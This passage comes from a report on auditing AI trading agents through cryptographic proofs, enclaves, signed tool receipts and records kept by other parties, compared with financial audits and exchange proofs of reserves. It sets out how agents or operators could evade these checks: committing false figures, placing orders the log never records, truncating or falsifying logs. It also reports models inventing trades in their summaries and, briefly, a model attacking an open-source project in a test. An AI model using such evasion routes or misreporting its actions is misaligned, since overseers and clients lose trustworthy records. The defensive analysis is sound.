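Every test case needs a correct answer to mark the model against. For a guardrail that judges investment advice, experts would have to supply the answers. At ten minutes a case, 40,000 cases would take one expert more than three years of full-time work. The company sees the cases when it makes the proof, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next version of the model. Luck and colleagues conclude that reliable auditing needs a continuous supply of fresh data. The result also holds only for cases like the ones the auditor drew. If markets crash and clients start asking different questions, she'll need a new sample.

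The remedy works less well for audits of privacy. When a company promises to train a model in a way that reveals very little about any one person's data, the proof concerns training data that the company chose, and the auditor can't replace it with her own. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the company could prove that every record came from a different person, but they leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop every form of the attack.

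An auditor with fresh data can still measure the wrong thing. The fairness audits compared how often two groups received a favourable decision. A lender could pass that test and still reject equally reliable borrowers from the two groups at different rates. Allen and colleagues note that even defining fairness usually involves substantial tradeoffs, so whoever writes the predicate makes a choice that others may reasonably dispute.

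### Updating rules and choosing thresholds

People who favour proofs can answer part of this objection well by pointing out that predicates can change. Once somebody notices an agent splitting a large purchase into small orders, the broker can add a cap on the day's total. It can also keep testing its models on new cases. If it has kept its committed records, it can apply the new predicate to last year's orders, so anyone who relies on updates has a reason to support sealed records. Updates still come too late to prevent the harm that prompted them.

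People who favour inspection have to admit that many useful rules are simple thresholds. Limits on order size, total exposure and customer age can each be checked by comparing two numbers. Project Mandala, the central banks' payments trial, was limited to quantifiable rules like these.

Lawmakers can state more rules in advance by writing them as thresholds. If the law capped a client's holding in any one company at 20% of their savings, firms could easily prove compliance for every order, and the cap would protect the client with $60,000. It would also block some sensible purchases. The greater danger is that firms would treat the cap as their whole duty because it is the part they can prove. The law would need to state that proving compliance with the cap doesn't settle whether the advice was suitable. Otherwise the client with $500,000 and a house to pay for would have no grounds for complaint.

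## Whether the hidden facts are true and complete

Even a cap that everyone accepts does no good if the broker checks it against the wrong number. Suppose the agent commits to $42,000, but the broker's order system holds an order for $58,000. The regulator subtracts the commitment from the $50,000 limit, as before, and gets a commitment to 8,000. Both 42,000 and 8,000 lie in the permitted range, so the agent can produce valid proofs for both. The calculation never uses the real figure, which would have left −8,000 and made a valid proof impossible.

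A proof can be correct even if the hidden value in it differs from the value in the authoritative record. Better mathematics wouldn't solve this problem of source integrity, which Gopalakrishna considers the main limit on using cryptography to enforce rules on agents, rather than the resources needed to produce proofs. An attacker who controls the agent could choose a false figure, but the agent could also make a mistake, such as reading an old draft of the order or calculating its value from yesterday's share price.

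### Getting the figure from its source

In the weakest of Gopalakrishna's remedies, the order system sends the agent the amount, along with its signature tying the amount to the commitment. An agent that swapped in a commitment to 42,000 would have no signature for it. But the agent can still read the amount and could leak it.

He prefers to put the proving program next to the order system, which signs the commitment before it is sent anywhere. The agent never handles the amount, so it can neither change it nor reveal it. With either arrangement, the regulator has to trust the broker's own order system, its signing key and the staff who run it. This protects well against a hijacked agent but poorly against a dishonest broker. She could rely more on a signature from the exchange that received the order.

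Most outside records are unsigned. To enforce a rule that no client may put more than 20% of her savings into one company, for example, a broker needs the client's bank balance. Her bank's website sends it over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Allen and colleagues explain that TLS protects the data with a key that the bank and the client share, so the client could forge a balance and nobody else could tell. They describe ways to prevent this that work with existing websites. An enclave can log in and fetch the balance itself, if the verifier trusts the chip maker. In a system called DECO, the client and an intermediary each hold part of the key, so she can't forge the page unless the intermediary helps her. She then proves that her balance is above some amount without revealing the exact figure. In a faster version, the intermediary relays the encrypted traffic, but attackers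 who can redirect internet traffic could defeat it.

These methods show that the figure came from the bank, but not that it is correct. That is usually enough for a bank balance. It is less reassuring if the source is a form the client filled in two years ago.

### Tying the proof to an enclave

Gopalakrishna's strongest remedy, published in August, combines the proof with a secure enclave so that neither is any use without the other:

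1. The gateway that checks proofs issues a fresh random number for the order.
2. A proving program inside an enclave reads the amount from the order system and commits to it.
3. The chip signs a report identifying the program. The report includes a hash of the commitment, the predicate and its version, the random number and the order's reference.
4. The program makes the proof, mixing a hash of the signed report into the calculation that produces the challenge.
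5. The gateway checks the signature on the report, the identity of the program, the random number and the hash, and then the proof itself.

The report is tied to this commitment alone, and the proof to this report alone, so an attacker can't attach a genuine report to somebody else's proof. Governance staff sign the identity of the permitted program, just as they sign the limit, so a hijacked agent can't substitute its own program.

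Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock authority in place of a real chip. Anyone can work out the mock's master key, so the tests show that the parts fit together but not that the system would withstand an attack. Testing also revealed that, in an early version, every proof failed if staff hadn't registered a permitted program, because the prover mixed the report into its calculation and the gateway didn't. On real hardware, a proof of about 600 bytes would come with a report of several kilobytes, and staff would have to register the program again each time they rebuilt it.

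The report identifies the program but not its inputs. Amazon's enclaves have no network connection of their own, so the program has to reach the order system through the surrounding machine, whose operator might give the program a false figure. To prevent this, the program needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and a built-in way to recognise the real order system. Gopalakrishna specifies both but hasn't measured how they perform. Enclaves also offer limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes. Errors in the proof code can undermine all of these remedies, for example if a programmer omits part of the statement from the hash that generates the challenge.

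Even if everything else works, the order system's record may be wrong. If the record shows $42,000 but the order that reached the market was for $58,000, the enclave will read, commit to and prove the wrong number.

### Signed receipts for what an agent does

The client usually learns what her agent did from the agent's own summary. Proof that a particular model wrote the summary wouldn't show that the summary is true, because a model can run exactly as designed and still report a trade that never happened. Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that users of everyday agents worry much more about invented results than about providers secretly swapping the model.

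In Basu's system, the model asks for an action and ordinary software carries it out. The software writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results and some key facts. It signs the receipt with a key that the model can't reach. The model then labels each claim in its answer with its origin, such as a tool's output, an inference or an outside source, and the software compares the claims with the receipts. If the model tells a client that it bought $42,000 of shares but the receipt records $58,000, the client gets a warning.

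Basu tested this on 1,800 made-up exchanges in four languages, with planted errors in 1,200 of them. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean exchanges and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative, a trained classifier, caught 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. The system's detection rate ranged from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented sources. The six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%, so the 91% figure may be slightly too high. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones.

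When the system marked a response as fully verified, it was correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from tools that had returned wrong data, which receipts can't detect. A proof about a false record has the same weakness, but receipts are at least based on what the tool returned rather than on what the agent says it returned.

A regulator would get less from these receipts than the client does. The same secret key both signs and checks them, so a broker that holds the key can forge any receipt. The signature also doesn't cover the fields for the number of results and the key facts, so an auditor would need the stored output to check those.

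Approvals raise a similar question about who wrote the record. The client says she never wanted the shares, but the agent's log may show that she clicked "confirm". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) constructs a case in which an agent's chat window records a user's confirmation of an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the policy requires an approval from that server, sending the email broke the policy, whatever the chat window recorded. The broker's equivalent would be an approval that names the share and the amount, recorded by a system the agent can't write to. That record still wouldn't show what the client understood when she approved the order.

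### Orders that never reached the log

If the agent logs in to the broker's website with the client's password and buys shares there, it produces no proof. The purchase also leaves no gap in the gateway's log, because the entries before and after it still link up.

The first defence is to close the other routes. Gopalakrishna had the trading server refuse orders without a valid proof. He also checked that his proving program was cut off from the rest of the network by trying to connect to it with the restrictions on and then off. A regulator would want someone to run the same test on every route to the market, including the website and the phone line.

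Sequence numbers help protect the entries that do reach the log. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a log in which each entry has a number and a hash that requires a secret key, and reports that the software detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. Cutting off the end of a log is harder to notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last 20 entries looks like a shorter log. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a plain hash chain missed changes to the last of 10,000 entries. Adding a Merkle tree caught those changes, but checking a single log still couldn't reveal that an operator was keeping two versions, each internally consistent.

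The broker could deal with most of this by sending the regulator the number of entries and the latest hash every evening, but it could still leave an order out in the first place.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software that runs an agent writes a false record from the start. The researchers made one program leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The program's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Records can also go wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, left some of the model's tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, because it rejected certain replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

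Careful reading isn't enough to detect altered records. The AI reader that was best at telling altered records from clean ones spotted 49% of the alterations, and groups of three people deciding by majority vote spotted 37%. Dai and colleagues did much better by keeping a second record outside the program and comparing the two in both directions. On one set of runs, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

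Zhao proves that a second record of some kind is necessary. Suppose that on one morning the agent places three orders, all under the limit, and that in an alternative version of that morning it places the same three plus a fourth for $58,000 that it doesn't log. The log, its signatures and its hashes are identical in both cases. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same conclusion in both, and "every order complied" would be wrong in one of them. A single confirmed breach is enough to disprove that conclusion, but to support it she needs a record that the agent and its operators don't write and that would have shown the fourth order.

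For the broker, the obvious second record is the exchange's list of trades. The table shows what a comparison might turn up.

| Broker's log | Exchange's list | What the auditor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | $42,000 | Nothing more about the amount |
| $42,000 | $58,000 | Which figure is wrong, and why |
| No entry | $30,000 | Who placed the order, and by what route |
| $25,000 | No entry | Whether the order failed or never existed |

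An order missing from the log doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved, since the client may have placed it herself from the same account. In Zhao's email case, the agent's log shows three messages and the mail gateway shows four, and the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth without another record. Zhao would have the auditor report that the sender is undetermined and name the record she needs.

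The comparison doesn't have to reveal the amounts to the auditor. The exchange could sign its own commitment, *C*′, to the amount it received, using a random number *r*′ that it shares with the broker. The auditor subtracts it from the commitment in the broker's log:

*C* − *C*′ = (42,000 − 58,000) × *G* + (*r* − *r*′) × *H*

If the amounts were equal, the part with *G* would disappear. The broker could then use Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knew the number multiplying *H*, which it can't feasibly do when the amounts differ. So if the exchange cooperates, a proof can cover both the truth of the figure and the completeness of the list. The auditor's log would still contain little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends measuring separately how many actions a log mentions and whether it holds enough to reconstruct each one. A log of commitments would do well on the first measure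 and badly on the second.

Trades on another exchange would appear in neither list. A crypto firm can similarly prove what it owns but leave out a debt. The auditor therefore has to know which outside records to ask for.

### How long a proof stays good evidence

To recheck a proof after three years, the regulator needs the proof itself, the version of the predicate that applied, the public keys, and software that still runs. The broker can keep all of these, but it can't guarantee that the mathematical problem behind the proof is still hard to solve.

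On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

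Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. It told them to look out for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, but still accepted RSA, an older method that relies on a different problem. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures and encryption, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reads the advice in much the same way. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified RSA and one of the larger curves, so he would expect to see them again with or without a new attack.

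The disagreement matters for the broker because both versions of Gopalakrishna's system use curves of about 256 bits. The public statements don't settle whether the new attacks work on them, but it is easy to see what would happen if they did. A commitment is binding only as long as nobody knows how *H* relates to *G*. If someone worked out that *H* was 2 × *G*, then

42,000 × *G* + *r* × *H* = 58,000 × *G* + (*r* − 8,000) × *H*

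The same commitment would open to either amount. Anyone who knew this could place an order for $58,000 and produce a valid proof that it was under the limit. They could probably also work out the governance team's signing key and approve a higher limit. The client's privacy would still be protected, because these commitments hide the amount perfectly, even from someone who can break the binding. By contrast, an attacker who has saved old messages protected by ordinary encryption can read them once the attack works.

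A proof made before anybody had the attack would still be sound, but the regulator would need to know when the broker made the proof and when the attack first became available. A hash-chained log can help establish the first date, since its hashes don't depend on elliptic curves. It helps more if someone outside the broker holds a copy of the latest hash from that time. The second date is much harder to establish, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery timelines and somebody else may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. Old proofs would therefore be much weaker evidence, even if all of them were honest.

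The original records would keep their value as evidence, because the client's message and the exchange's list of trades never depended on a mathematical problem being hard. A signature on them might become worthless, but an investigator could still compare copies held by different people and ask who had kept them. A broker could also use the records to make new proofs with a different method, which it could not do if it had kept only the old proofs. Brokers would be sensible to hash their existing records and proofs now and publish the result, so that they can later show what existed before any attack became widespread.

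New proofs could rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so neither an attack on the curves nor the known quantum method for breaking them would affect the proofs. Hash-based proofs are generally much larger than Gopalakrishna's 608 bytes. The regulator also can't subtract a hash from $50,000, so the broker has to prove both that it calculated the hash correctly and that the amount is under the limit. Hash-based proofs might even survive in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. The cryptographer Matthew Green mentioned Minicrypt in July (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that doesn't happen, Green thought this was an excellent time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world is already changing its algorithms.

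Newer methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for use after quantum computers arrive, although no system in use was affected. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that being able to change algorithms now matters more than confidence in any one of them. Changing the algorithm would protect the broker's future orders, but applying the new one to last year's orders would require the records.

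## What financial audits and proofs of reserves show

Accountants and cryptographers have both tried to show whether a company has the money it claims. Some crypto exchanges, which hold coins for their customers, publish a cryptographic proof that they could pay everyone back. Listed companies must let an independent auditor examine their accounts. An audit takes longer and costs more than a cryptographic proof, but an auditor can look for debts and weaknesses that the company would prefer not to disclose.

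### How an auditor weighs evidence

The PCAOB, which sets the American standards for audits of listed companies, requires auditors to have enough evidence and, separately, requires that evidence to be good. An auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so many proofs about figures from an unreliable order system would reassure her little more than one would.

Audit evidence has to be relevant, and its relevance depends partly on the direction of the test. To check that an exchange's coins exist, an auditor can start with its list of coins and look for each one. That test would not reveal a debt missing from the accounts. To find one, the auditor has to start elsewhere, such as with a lender or an unexplained payment, and check whether the accounts include a matching debt. The timing and level of detail of a test also matter.

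Evidence has to be reliable, so auditors prefer original documents and outside sources. Asking staff questions is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching staff work helps, but it covers only that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. An auditor can also reperform a control, for example by matching an exchange's wallets to its customers' balances herself instead of reading the staff's version.

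A bank statement that reaches the auditor through the company is weaker evidence than one she gets from the bank, because the company could have edited it. Auditors must evaluate outside electronic information of this kind for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

Confirmation avoids the problem because the auditor gets evidence directly from the outside party. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request directly and receives the reply directly. She may get better evidence by leaving the amount blank for the bank to fill in. If she sends requests through an intermediary, the company must not be able to override the intermediary's controls. For cash that others hold for the company, she should either obtain confirmation or look directly at the holder's records. The American Institute of CPAs approved a similar requirement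 in May (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA's Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*).

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* bars auditors from assuming either that managers are honest or that they are dishonest. If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must do more work to find out why. If she can't get enough evidence, she must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit. Even a clean opinion gives only "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The German payments company Wirecard received clean opinions for years before its auditor found in 2020 that it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion of supposed bank balances.

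A cryptographic proof can fit into a financial audit. The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item instead of a sample, for example when the test can be automated. A proof covering every customer's balance would be such a test, though the auditor would still have to decide what it was evidence of.

### How an exchange proves what it owes

Early proofs of reserves showed only the coins in an exchange's wallets. A modern one also covers what the exchange owes its customers. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, has used a zero-knowledge version since 2023. Leaving out some engineering, it works like this for a single type of coin:

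1. The exchange chooses a moment and takes a snapshot of every customer's balance.
2. It hashes each customer's identifier and balance, and combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, the structure a broker could use to seal its daily records. It publishes the root.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it built the root from a list of balances, that no customer's overall balance is negative, and that the balances add up to a published total.
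4. Each customer receives her own entry and the neighbouring hashes. She checks that the entry shows the right balance and leads to the published root.
5. The exchange publishes the addresses of its wallets and shows that it controls them, for example by signing a message with their keys. Anyone can look up the coins at those addresses on the public blockchain.
6. Anyone can then compare the coins in the wallets with the total owed to customers.

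The ban on negative balances prevents an easy fraud. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100 coins. If it could invent a customer with a balance of −40, the published total would fall to 60 and every real customer would still find the right balance in her entry.

The zero-knowledge proof covers only the customers on the exchange's list, so it can't detect any who were left off. Customers have to find omissions by checking whether they were included. Suppose an exchange leaves out 200 customers and each has an independent 1% chance of checking. The chance that none of them notices is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The exchange could reduce its risk of being caught by leaving out accounts that nobody has logged into for years.

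Negative confirmation in financial audits has the same weakness. Auditors write to customers and ask them to reply only if the stated balance is wrong, so silence could mean that the balance is right or that the customer never read the letter. The PCAOB therefore doesn't accept negative confirmations alone as sufficient evidence. An exchange that relies on customers to check the tree similarly treats silence as agreement.

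### Forty borrowed coins

Suppose the exchange lists every customer correctly and owes them 100 coins, but has only 60 after losing 40 in bad trades. The day before the snapshot, it borrows 40 coins from another firm and promises to return them two days later. The proof covers balances owed to customers, so it doesn't include the loan.

| | In the proof | In complete accounts that day | After repaying the loan |
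|---|---|---|---|
| Coins in the wallets | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Owed to customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owed to the lender | Left out | 40 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The proof passes because the coins are on the blockchain, the exchange controls them, and customers who check will find the right balances. But the exchange's own coins cover only 60% of what it owes customers. If it collapsed before repaying the loan, customers would recover about 71% if the lender had an equal claim on the 100 coins, and 60% if the lender had to be paid first.

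At an interest rate of 10% a year, an exchange that borrows 40 coins for two days to pass a snapshot pays about 0.02 coins, compared with four coins for a full year. An outsider could make the fraud more expensive by choosing the time of the snapshot at random and giving no warning, because the exchange would have to keep the borrowed coins all the time. Two exchanges could also lend each other the same coins for snapshots on different days, so regulators should require all exchanges to take their snapshots at the same time. Neither measure would reveal that an exchange was holding coins on a long-term loan.

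An auditor has a better chance of finding the loan because companies use double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction has two matching sides. If the exchange gains 40 coins, its accounts must include a matching entry, such as a new debt, a sale or a payment from the owners. To hide the loan, the exchange has to invent another explanation for the coins. If it claims that the owners paid them in, the auditor can ask the owners for evidence. She can also see on the blockchain that 40 coins arrived the day before the snapshot, and ask who sent them.

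When the auditor confirms a company's cash with a bank, the PCAOB tells her to consider also asking the bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees. That would help if the coins came from a firm that also held the exchange's cash, but she would need another clue if they came from a firm she had never heard of.

The PCAOB's evidence standard lists five kinds of claim a company makes in its accounts. Comparing a proof of reserves with that list shows how much of an auditor's job the proof leaves undone.

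| Claim | What it means for the exchange | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The coins are there | They were there at the time of the snapshot |
| Completeness | The accounts include every debt | Customer balances only, and only if enough customers check |
| Rights and obligations | The exchange has a right to the coins, and the debts are its own | It controls the wallets |
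| Valuation | The amounts are right | The number of coins, but not what a loan or other asset is worth |
| Presentation | The accounts describe everything properly | Nothing |

The exchange could extend the proof by adding its lenders to the tree and letting them check their entries. A lender could then expose a missing loan by checking and complaining, but would have little reason to do so if they expected the coins back the next day or knew why the exchange had borrowed them.

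### Checks chosen by management

In March 2023, four months after the exchange FTX collapsed, the PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) warned customers to exercise "extreme caution" with proof-of-reserve reports. It noted that these reports cover a single moment, and that the exchange might lend or spend the assets afterwards. The reports probably don't cover the exchange's debts or show whether it borrowed the assets. They also give no assurance about its governance or its internal controls, which are the procedures for preventing mistakes and theft.

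The advisory isn't a rule, and it gives the views of staff in the PCAOB's investor advocate's office, not necessarily those of the Board. It concerns reports by accountants and other outside firms, so some of its criticisms apply less to the newer cryptographic proofs. A zero-knowledge proof does cover debts to customers, and anyone can verify its arithmetic. The criticisms about timing, borrowed assets and controls apply equally to the reports and the proofs.

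Some of these reports come from what accountants call agreed-upon procedures. In the arrangement the staff described, the exchange's managers choose the checks. The outside firm carries them out and reports what it found, but gives no opinion on whether the checks were enough. For example, managers might ask an accountant to check that three wallets held at least 100 coins at midnight on 31 October. The accountant could truthfully report that they did without asking where the coins had come from.

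A proof of compliance for an AI agent has the same limitation if the operator writes the predicate. An outside auditor who learned about the business and then chose the predicate would produce much better evidence with the same mathematics.

American lawmakers have since required both narrow checks and full audits for stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, issuers must have an accounting firm examine their monthly reserve reports. Issuers with more than $50 billion of coins outstanding generally need audited annual accounts as well. The Act doesn't impose these duties on exchanges for the coins they hold for customers.

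### Binance after the theft

Binance had to rely on its proof of reserves after hackers took about $6.34 billion of digital assets on 29 October 2026. Two days later, Binance (2026) said that it had replaced 90% of what was stolen and that ten major tokens were fully backed. It had taken a new snapshot at midnight that morning, but the full zero-knowledge proof would take 40 to 50 hours to generate. Until it was ready, customers couldn't verify the whole claim. Withdrawals were still closed, so they couldn't test it by taking their coins out either.

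In its *Initial Findings and Response Update* of 3 November, Binance reported that it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens and that customers could verify this on its website. Two days later, *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins* (Daodu, 2026) reported that Binance had widened the proof from 10 tokens to 44 but that the public couldn't yet verify the new version. The zero-knowledge proof was due in another 50 to 60 hours. Binance was gradually reopening withdrawals, which gave customers a cruder but very convincing way to test its claim.

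Binance said the replacement money came from its emergency fund, an insurance fund for its futures business, and its own treasury. Daodu noted that the company hadn't disclosed how much came from each. Customers could look up the first two funds separately, but the proof of reserves showed each customer only that her own assets were backed. Binance is a private company and doesn't publish its earnings, so outsiders would find it hard to judge how much the losses had weakened it. None of this suggests that Binance borrowed the coins, but the proof would have verified either way.

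The proof was still useful because customers wanted to know within days whether their coins were there, and a full audit of a company this size would normally take months. But a snapshot on 28 October could have been accurate and given no hint of the coming theft, because the hackers exploited weaknesses in Binance's systems rather than a shortage of coins. On 7 December, The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi's Financial Services Regulatory Authority was reviewing Binance's governance, its use of outside suppliers and how it stored customers' coins, none of which a proof of reserves covers.

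### Project Mandala

Central banks have tested a more ambitious system, in which banks prove that a payment follows the rules before any money moves. *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the first phase of this experiment, Project Mandala. The BIS, which is owned by central banks, ran the project with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, and the Bank of France also contributed. None of the participants committed to using the system.

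Each bank runs its own copy of the software, which includes a rules engine and a proof engine. The sending bank enters the two countries, the type of transaction and the amount. The rules engine uses these to find the relevant rules, asks the receiving bank or a central bank for any it lacks, and produces a checklist. The proof engine then works through the checklist in one of three ways:

- *One bank has all the data.* To screen a client against a public sanctions list, the sending bank makes a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly. The proof includes a hash of the list, so the receiving bank can tell whether it was the right version.
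- *Two institutions each have part of the data.* The receiving bank may have a private sanctions list that it doesn't want to share, while the sending bank doesn't want to share its client's details. They use multi-party computation, a method that lets them calculate the answer together without revealing their inputs. Both then sign a message confirming that they have finished.
- *A bank is applying its own internal policy.* It can run the check itself without producing a proof.

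The second method gives an outsider weaker evidence than the first. The signatures identify the institutions that vouched for the result, but the outsider can't use them to recheck the calculation. The first multi-party software the project tried also couldn't fully prevent a participant from breaking the protocol and exposing private data. The project added a second version that stops if it detects possible cheating.

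The software collects the results under a single reference number. The project showed that a test message on Swift, the main messaging network for international payments, could carry this number. The project also built a smart contract that transferred a digital currency only if every proof in the set was valid.

#### A loan and an investment

The first test case was a loan from Singapore to a company in Malaysia. Malaysian companies need their central bank's approval before their foreign-currency borrowing from unrelated foreign lenders exceeds the equivalent of 100 million ringgit. For example, a company that already owes 80 million needs approval to borrow another 30 million. Under the existing process, the company declares its borrowing to its bank and, if it needs approval, provides a letter from the central bank. If a required letter is missing, the bank sends the money back.

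Mandala's software compares the loan with the central bank's records of approvals and outstanding debts before the lender pays. This improves on the company's declaration because the central bank keeps the record and has no reason to understate the debt. The commercial bank reports the payment immediately and the software updates the company's total, so the central bank no longer has to match loans and repayments by hand.

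In the second case, a South Korean company bought debt securities from an Australian company and paid partly by cancelling debt that the Australian company owed it. Korean rules set separate thresholds for the purchase, the amount cancelled and the amount transferred. Suppose the purchase is $150,000 and the companies cancel $30,000, leaving $120,000 to transfer. The purchase is above $100,000, so the buyer must report it to the Bank of Korea. The cancelled amount is above $5,000, so it needs a report too, to a foreign exchange bank or, if more than two parties are involved, to the Bank of Korea.

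Splitting the purchase may not avoid the report, because the bank adds up the year's purchases. Three purchases of $40,000 would total $120,000 and trigger it. But the total, as BIS summarises the rule, includes only purchases above $5,000. A buyer could make 30 purchases of exactly $5,000, spend $150,000 and stay below the reporting threshold. Mandala could prove that all 30 complied, but a supervisor would have to look at the pattern to suspect a problem.

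#### Whether a valid proof is enough for an audit

The project chose rules it could reduce to numbers or lists because these are easy to encode. It left out checks on new customers, on who ultimately owns a company, and on clients who need closer scrutiny. A company could therefore pass the sanctions check under its own name even if a person on the sanctions list secretly owned it. The project also left out the duty to report the deal to Australia's financial intelligence agency afterwards.

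The report says of auditing that "a cryptographically valid proof is sufficient to verify compliance with all relevant measures". This is plausible if "auditing" means confirming that a bank ran the listed checks. It doesn't hold for an audit in the PCAOB's sense, where the auditor would also want to know whether the list was right. If a bank entered the wrong transaction type, the rules engine could produce a shorter checklist, and every proof for it would still be valid.

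In the BIS design, central banks, as supervisors, could see the details of particular checks as well as the proofs. These details include the policies applied, information about the sender and recipient, and each institution's history. The receiving bank could repeat the public sanctions check itself. The report also suggests that a regulator could automatically spot-check the inputs to the zero-knowledge proofs, using other privacy technology to protect customers. The design is therefore closer to sealed records with limited access than to proof without inspection.

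The project also left legal liability for later. The report raises, but doesn't settle, the question of who is responsible if a lender relies on a central bank's outdated copy of the rules, or if a receiving bank trusts the sending bank's check and skips its own. For now, banks remain responsible for interpreting the rules. Until a regulator or a court settles these questions, a cautious bank will probably repeat the checks, which would remove much of the expected saving.

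The first phase gave no measured figure for savings in a working bank. In November 2025, BIS announced a second phase on its *Project Mandala* page to measure the benefits, try more uses and see whether other payment systems could adopt the technology. The central banks of India, Kuwait and the Philippines joined, France became a full partner, and South Korea isn't on the new list. When BIS last updated the page, on 30 November 2025, it described the project as ongoing and had published no results there from the second phase.

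In the same announcement, BIS said the first phase had shown potential to automate compliance and improve privacy with zero-knowledge proofs. This was encouragement from central banks, but it did not give permission to replace records. According to the 2024 report, regulators would still need to approve cryptographic proofs before the system could be used more widely. A separate BIS experiment from November 2025, *Project Tamga*, is looking at how supervisors could verify licences and similar documents from other countries. It would help them confirm who issued a document before they rely on it.

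### Records of automated trading

Securities regulators already supervise computers that trade without a person approving each order, and they rely mainly on records. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, firms using high-frequency trading algorithms must keep accurate, chronological records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to the regulator on request. The regulator can also ask for a description of a firm's strategies, its trading limits and details of how it tested its systems. EU transaction reports identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

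In the United States, a broker has to record the terms of each order and when it received and executed the order. In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that tracks orders from the customer through brokers to the market. Regulators can use it to connect orders that look harmless separately. For example, a trader who split a large purchase among five brokers could stay under the limit at each one, and only someone with records from all five would see the whole position.

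A log like Gopalakrishna's, which contains commitments instead of amounts, wouldn't allow this kind of search. The broker could keep it alongside the full record, and its proofs would help show that the limit check had worked on every order. But the broker couldn't send the regulator the proofs instead of the orders. The order records would show that the client's agent bought $42,000 of shares and when, but they needn't explain why it chose them.

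### Where AI actions differ from money

Many of these lessons apply to AI. An AI company could switch to a cheaper model after an audit, much as an exchange could return borrowed coins after a snapshot. As with exchanges, an outsider should choose when to check, obtain evidence from outside the company, and examine how the company controls its systems between checks.

Most financial transactions involve someone with an opposing interest, which gives financial auditors an advantage that auditors of AI often lack. The firm that lent the exchange 40 coins wants them back, so it keeps its own record of the loan and would normally complain if the exchange denied the debt. An agent's share order also leaves records with the stock exchange, the seller and the seller's broker. But if the agent reads a client's medical file or rejects her job application without telling her why, the company that ran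 the agent may hold the only record. When Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during the UK AI Security Institute's test, the maintainer could see the code it submitted, but the institute held the transcripts showing where the code had come from.

Most AI actions also have no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping. Coins in an exchange's wallets must have come from somewhere, and an auditor can ask for the other side of the transaction. An agent can read a confidential file without changing it, which leaves no discrepancy in any total. The file server's log could serve as a second entry, but if the same company controlled both logs, neither would be kept by a party with a reason to dispute the other.

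Financial auditors can also measure most errors in money. They look for material errors, meaning those large enough to matter to investors, and can sign off on accounts that contain small ones. The harms that AI agents cause are harder to add up. If a broker's AI adviser gives suitable advice to 999,999 clients and persuades one to invest the money she needs for surgery, the error rate is one in a million. That rate may justify approving the system, but it doesn't determine what the broker owes her.

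Regulators can sometimes create a counterparty where there is no natural one. For investment advice, the obvious choice is the client. If the broker had to send her a signed copy of each conversation with its adviser when the conversation ended, she would have a record that the broker couldn't change later, and a strong reason to produce it if the advice turned out badly.

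## What an injured person needs to bring a claim

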